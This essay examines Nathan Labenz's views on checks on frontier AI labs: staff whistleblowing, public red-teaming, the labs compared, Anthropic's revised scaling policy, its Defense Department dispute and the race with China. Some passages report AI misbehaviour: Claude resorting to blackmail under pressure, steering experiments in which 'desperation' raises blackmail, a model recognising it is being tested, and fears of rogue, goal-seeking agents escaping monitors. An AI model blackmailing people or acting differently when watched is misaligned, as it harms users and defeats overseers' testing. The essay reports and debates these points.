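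The crisis is mixed evidence for this. It showed that OpenAI's employees could defeat the board, but they used that power to bring back the chief executive whom the board had judged untrustworthy. Labenz wrote in his essay that more than 95% of the staff supported Altman. The less than 5% who hadn't signed the letter were about as many people as he was hoping for, but not signing a letter is a much smaller step than publicly denouncing your employer.

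The 35 would also be using a different kind of pressure. The mass threat to resign worked because OpenAI would have been almost worthless without its staff, and because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A company can replace 35 people, so they would have to persuade outsiders with what they knew, and someone outside would then have to act.

Labenz was asking people to be ready to give up large sums, and he recognised that money would also discourage them. When the board fired Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a company valuation of around $90 billion, and Labenz doubted they would have got full value for those shares if they had moved to Microsoft. Loyalty to Altman and financial interest both gave them reason to want him back, so we can't tell from the episode which mattered more. Employees now have more at stake. KTVU put OpenAI's value at $852 billion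 in 2026, more than nine times as much. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged at the trial that his own equity was worth more than $10 million.

Wiblin fairly replied to Klein that the board never explained why anyone should press the off button, so nobody knows what the staff would have done if they had heard a good argument. The safety resignations of 2024 came closer to a test, because Jan Leike, for one, explained why he left. He and his colleagues got attention, but the government didn't step in and OpenAI didn't stop. Fewer than 35 people left, and they did so over several months, so Labenz's number remains untested. The resignations suggest that he was right about attention and too hopeful about what it would lead to. Former employees had more effect in 2025, when they helped block the plan to end the nonprofit's control. By then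 they had a specific demand, and attorneys general had the authority to act on it.

### Protecting people who speak up, and testing in public

Labenz's essay proposed ways to make this check less dependent on heroism. He wanted whistleblower protection specific to AI, having learned that even a careful, private complaint could hurt the person who made it. He hoped the new organisations testing models for the labs would write protections into their contracts. He also wanted the government to establish that a lab can't cut off its red team for reporting concerns.

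Such rules would have to settle whether to protect conversations with outsiders, which his own removal left open. He had consulted friends outside OpenAI before he reached the director, so a rule that protected only reports to the board would not clearly have covered him. But protecting conversations with outside experts would limit a lab's ability to keep an unreleased model secret. Labenz didn't say where he would draw the line.

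He also found that it is hard to know when to speak. In late 2022 he held back from going to the press, reasoning that he could always tell the story later. Within months OpenAI looked more responsible than he had feared, so an early alarm might have been unfair. But he was reassured partly by promises that OpenAI later failed to keep. Legal protection would make speaking out less risky, but employees would still have to judge whether a bad month at a lab was the start of something worse.

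The boldest proposal was public red-teaming. Any developer whose model passed the reporting threshold in President Biden's order could keep its training methods secret but would have to let the public test the model during training. The leading labs had already promised to give outside testers access, but tended to keep the findings confidential. Labenz thought the public had a right to know what the most advanced systems could do. He argued that no small team could find that out, because the range of possible behaviour was too large and people had only ever come to understand such systems collectively and over time.

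This would address the problem that only employees know enough to object. Outsiders who had used a model themselves wouldn't need 35 insiders to describe it. Using the model might also have helped the director who had only seen a demonstration.

But a model still in training has usually not yet learned to refuse anything. Labenz could accept that in the early GPT-4 because it was too weak to do catastrophic harm, but its successors might be capable of such harm. Public testing would therefore be most dangerous with the models that the public most needs to know about. A lab could admit only vetted testers and monitor what they typed, but that would restore much of the secrecy Labenz was trying to end.

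He did not want labs to publish the models themselves. He expected AI to become too powerful for unrestricted use, and wrote that even the United States limits the right to bear arms to conventional weapons and doesn't let individuals own missiles. A lab can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a copy that people have downloaded. He was more relaxed about training data and suggested that companies let people comb through it before training and help control what a model learns.

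## How he compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with OpenAI

In August 2023 Labenz said it was hard to imagine "a much better game board" for building powerful AI. He argued that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all took the risk of human extinction seriously, and that a field led by people who dismissed it would have been worse. 80,000 Hours used the phrase in its interview with him that November.

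By then Labenz had reservations about both Meta and Anthropic. Meta published its models' weights, so anyone could download them and cheaply remove the safeguards. Anthropic told staff about some of its work only if they needed to know. Labenz had just come to see employees as the last check on a lab, and he worried that too few people at Anthropic would know enough to question what it was building.

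The game board judgement was about what the leaders believed, and by early 2026 Labenz was puzzled by the gap between those beliefs and how they behaved in competition. On 11 February, in The Cognitive Revolution's live show *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, he told Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, that every frontier lab leader had read their "Eliezer Yudkowsky catechism". Yudkowsky is a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Many of the leaders had also said that nobody should start an arms race. Yet OpenAI had published a target date for an AI research "intern" and another, in 2028, for a full AI researcher. Anthropic seemed to Labenz more committed to automating AI research, "or more resigned to it maybe".

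Labenz compared the labs at greater length that month in an interview with Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo, two Yale students who host the Intelligence Horizon podcast. He republished it on The Cognitive Revolution as *Success without Dignity?* and wrote in his introduction that the three companies at the frontier were "at least reasonably responsible actors". He was more critical in the interview, where he said that they expected to build AI that improves itself and that nobody knew where that would lead. He didn't like it happening in "a few relatively small and kind of ideological companies".

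He thinks outsiders underrate the labs' ideology. In his view, defining AGI as a system that does everything better than people already sets a goal, so the definition isn't neutral. He had objected to OpenAI's "AGI focus" in 2023 for much the same reason. He said some people in the labs would welcome AI as humanity's successor and others like the idea of never having to work again, though he stressed that opinions inside the companies vary. A lab can be responsible in Labenz's sense, by testing its models and publishing the results, even if hardly anyone there asks whether to build AGI at all.

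### Anthropic and the character of Claude

Anthropic's model Claude did the most to make Labenz more hopeful. He used to think that human values were too complicated for an AI to learn, because evolution had built them haphazardly. He had once heard that Ilya Sutskever asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for something like the physics equation of love. He remembers thinking "we are screwed" if that was the kind of question OpenAI was asking.

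By 2026 he thought someone might build an AI that in some meaningful sense loves humanity. He gave much of the credit to Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, and her colleagues at Anthropic. He said it wasn't crazy to call Claude more ethical than the average person. He would rather give Claude access to his email than give it to a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. He said this knowing that Claude had in some cases resorted to blackmail under pressure.

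The email comparison sets a fairly low bar, since few people would hand a near-stranger their most sensitive messages. It also compares one human assistant, who could damage one employer by being dishonest, with one copy of Claude, even though a flaw in Claude would be present in every inbox it can read.

Labenz's standard has shifted as well. In the second half of his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said language models didn't seem to have goals of their own and he hoped it would stay that way. He wanted researchers to watch for consistent motivations and for models that deceive their users. Now he trusts Claude because it seems to have a consistent character. Anthropic trained that character on purpose, which is different from a goal that appears unplanned, but it is hard to tell from conversation how deep the training goes.

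In June 2026 one of Labenz's own guests, Cameron Berg, gave a reason for doubt. Berg, who studies whether AI models are conscious, was speaking on the live morning show that Labenz by then co-hosted with Prakash Narayanan. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) collects highlights from one week of the show. Berg described experiments in which Anthropic turned internal features of a model up or down. More "calmness" led to much less blackmail, and more "desperation" led to much more. Berg thinks that a model's leaning towards good or evil is shallow and easy to shift. If he is right, Claude may well be safe with an ordinary inbox but much less safe in situations where its character matters most.

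### The objection about goals

Sanok Dufallo thought Labenz was drawing comfort from the wrong evidence. The people who worried about AI in 2007 mainly feared agents that pursue goals in the world, not AI that failed to understand morality. Labs are now training such agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. Nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people want, and a chatbot that talks sensibly about ethics doesn't solve that problem.

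Labenz called this "a pretty good argument" and did not try to refute it. He answered that many people who make it imagine a single system far stronger than everything else, so that one mistake would be fatal. He instead sees a few leading models of roughly equal strength, running as millions of copies. The best models still need enormous computing power even as methods improve, which makes it hard for any one system to get far ahead of the rest. He borrowed an analogy from Mark Zuckerberg, whom he doesn't consider a great thinker on AI safety. Meta keeps scams and spam broadly under control because it has far more computing power than the scammers, and many competing AIs might keep a rogue one under control in the same way.

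His reply gives a reason to think a failure is less likely to be fatal, but it doesn't address Sanok Dufallo's reason for expecting failures. It also holds only if the failures are independent. A million copies of Claude would share the same flaw, and if the labs all train for results in similar ways, the monitoring models could share it too. The rough balance between labs could also disappear if one of them automates its research first.

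Labenz himself raised another difficulty, that the AIs might balance one another and leave no place for people. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who used to work at Anthropic, made that case on the June show. He fears that many small, sensible decisions to hand work over to AI could leave humans without power, even if every system does what its makers intended. He puts the chance of disaster at around 80%. Labenz's figure in February was "10 to 90%", a range so wide that he was effectively declining to make a forecast.

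He has asked many researchers whether anyone is working on a safety method that would stop him worrying, and says that basically nobody has one. Instead, the labs combine partial defences. They try to make bad behaviour rare, use monitors to catch most of the rest, and ban users who abuse the system. Labenz thinks this could be enough, but that spending on it is tiny compared with spending on making models stronger.

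### The responsible scaling policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had been the clearest formal difference between the company and its rivals. Labenz had understood it as a promise to go no further than the company safely could. In early 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and, as he summarised it, dropped its commitment to pause development under certain circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, a senior adviser at the company, published a long defence of the change.

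Labenz discussed Anthropic's policy change in March with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the Cognitive Revolution episode *Zvi's Mic Works!*. In his paraphrase, Anthropic reasoned that it couldn't leave the race by itself and that the world would be worse off if it did. He gave the company credit for changing the policy openly, but said he was "always very skeptical" when people argue that they are the good guys and the race is better with them in it. As far as he had seen, nobody had resigned over the change.

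Mowshowitz was harsher, although he had not yet read the new policy in detail and was relying on Anthropic's explanation and other people's critiques. He said the old policy had always allowed for changes, but Anthropic's staff had treated its commitments as serious, and people had relied on them when deciding whether to work there. In his view, nothing unexpected had happened since. He concluded that Anthropic was now asking the public to trust its judgement. He still preferred to have Anthropic in the race.

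Labenz asked Mowshowitz whether it would have been better for Anthropic to announce that it had a model it couldn't release. Labenz didn't answer the question himself, but he said he valued Holly Elmore, a campaigner who tries to shame Anthropic's staff over their former commitments, as a "little voice on my shoulder". He thought many people at Anthropic would have reacted to today's company much as she does if they had seen it five years earlier.

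In 2022 Labenz asked OpenAI's staff whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before launch, and they wouldn't tell him. Anthropic published such conditions, but later withdrew a central one as its models became more dangerous. His higher opinion of Anthropic now rests mostly on Claude's behaviour and the people who work at the company, and outsiders can't hold a company to either.

### The Defense Department and nationalisation

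Anthropic did keep another commitment. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Mowshowitz explained that the law was not enough for Anthropic because agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about Americans. Until now they lacked the people to analyse it all, but AI can do that work.

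The dispute was coming to a head the week Labenz spoke to the Yale students, and he said he backed Anthropic "100%". He considers not spying on the whole population a core American value. He argued that mass surveillance is one of the main things Americans fear about living under Chinese AI, and that their own Defense Department was now trying to force a company to help with it. He promised to give Anthropic more of his business if the government punished it, even if Claude wasn't always the best model.

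By the March episode, the department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company had gone to court. Labenz expected Anthropic to win and keep its customers. He defended the company but is stricter than it is on autonomous weapons. He said that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was "much more into that kind of thing than I am".

He could also see why a government might be nervous. Amodei hadn't seemed very afraid of the Defense Department, and Labenz took this as a sign of how much power the labs were gaining. A scenario from the economist Sam Hammond, in which an AI company raises a robot army and challenges the state, no longer sounded so crazy to him.

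When Zhang asked whether the government should take over frontier AI, Labenz said no, because he doesn't trust the government enough. He would take Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, over the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. In March, however, Labenz said that Altman had "a little bit of a roman caesar kind of vibe" and seemed to fancy that sort of power, though he thought Altman's funding of basic-income experiments was probably sincere.

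Labenz would oppose most of the rules he expects ordinary politicians to propose, such as bans on chatbots giving medical advice or therapy, which he sees as protecting existing professions. He wants the government instead to solve the coordination problem between the labs, so that none has to race because the others do. He also wants it to stop companies from secretly running what he calls "super high energy experiments" when their own leaders say the result could be terrible.

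Labenz offered no mechanism and admitted that he had no easy answers. His distrust of the government's current leadership makes a mechanism harder to find. A regulator with the power to halt dangerous training runs could also threaten to halt safe ones, and by his account this government had just tried to punish a lab for saying no. Rules enforced by an independent body might avoid this problem, but he didn't propose such a body.

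### Google DeepMind and Meta

Labenz says far less about Google DeepMind in these conversations than about OpenAI or Anthropic, and almost nothing about its safety work. His most specific remarks came in March, when Mowshowitz said Google was in danger of falling out of the top tier. Mowshowitz thought its Gemini models did well on benchmarks but were unpleasant to use, its coding tools were weak, and its teams were fighting one another.

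Labenz took Google's side. Google had robotics, self-driving cars and strong science teams, and he doubted that Hassabis and his senior colleagues Shane Legg and Jeff Dean would let it fall behind, since they had been "as prescient about this as anyone". He had also put the same test results and bedside updates to Gemini, Claude and GPT for months during his son's cancer treatment. He found them broadly comparable in accuracy and usefulness, and wouldn't have been much worse off with only one of them. Mowshowitz didn't rule Hassabis out, but he called the first months of 2026 crucial for Google and said he wouldn't be surprised if it had fallen behind by June or July.

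Labenz accepted that Gemini sometimes behaved strangely. Some models seem to berate themselves, and he thinks this deserves at least some concern in case AI systems have welfare. As an easy remedy, he suggested that Google could copy Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and replace "Claude" with "Gemini". Mowshowitz replied that Google could do this but wouldn't, because of its culture.

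Part of Mowshowitz's case was that Google was less focused than its rivals on getting AI to improve itself. Labenz didn't count this in Google's favour, though he might have, given what he had said about self-improving AI a few weeks earlier. He was defending Google as a competitor, so his remarks are poor evidence of how safe he thinks it is. Google also advertises on his podcast, as Anthropic does.

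Meta had dropped off his list of serious contenders by March, though he thought it might still disrupt the leaders' business by giving away a good enough model. His worry about published weights hadn't changed much since 2023. He told the Yale students that open models could be a great counterweight to concentrated power, but that releasing the wrong one might permanently put a bioweapons assistant into the public domain.

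### The race between the labs and the race with China

In February Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, and Labenz noticed that both had struggled to test them. Anthropic's model often recognised that it was being tested, so the company relied partly on an internal survey about whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it lacked tasks long enough to measure how well its model could work alone. Labenz warned that he was simplifying, but Mowshowitz described Anthropic's recent safety decisions in a similar way. He also said he would have released the model, and that no other lab publishes as much test data.

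Labenz didn't think China had forced either company to act as it did. He blamed their rivalry, which had led to attack advertisements at the Super Bowl, and said they might be "racing to the bottom". In 2023 he had hoped that leaders who understood the danger would avoid this.

He was talking to Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed AI threats for the State Department. Harris agreed about the race but thought Labenz had the order wrong. He argued that if China is six or twelve months behind, no American government can halt a dangerous project for long, so any plan has to deal with China first. He wants the United States to have ways to retaliate, because he doesn't expect a treaty to work. Each side would have to let the other inspect its chips and algorithms, and he sees nothing like the trust that would require.

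Sanok Dufallo asked Labenz about a common Washington strategy, which is to stay ahead of China and then use the lead to slow down just before AI becomes too powerful. "I hate that idea," Labenz said. The lead is a matter of months, and he doesn't believe anyone can solve all the problems of control, misuse and open models in that time. China would also respond. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, is much closer to China than to America, and its factories are easy to destroy and hard to rebuild.

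He also thinks the strategy is aimed at the wrong opponent. "The real aliens in this situation are the AIs, not the Chinese," he told the students. He is wary of the small group at the top of China's government, but would rather bet on reaching an understanding with other humans than on America's self-improving AI turning out better than China's. This is also why he praised Altman in 2023 for not using China as a reason to race.

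Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is bigger than it looks. He estimates that China would need about five years to make enough advanced chips for itself, even if its efforts went well. If he is right, Labenz is too pessimistic about how much time a lead could give the American labs. But they can use that time to slow down only if they do it together, and Labenz's account of February suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic would worry about each other long before they worried about China. Labenz therefore has a good answer to Harris on this point, because an agreement among the American labs is necessary whatever China does.

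Labenz's proposals for China are modest. He would keep the ban on selling advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them, which would preserve some leverage. He republishes other podcasts' interviews with Chinese researchers when he can, and hopes to visit the country. His most ambitious idea is a joint laboratory, modelled on the CERN physics centre and perhaps based in Singapore or on a Pacific island, where researchers from both countries would work on the most sensitive problems. The laboratory might build some of the trust Harris says is missing, but it wouldn't let either government see what the other was training at home.
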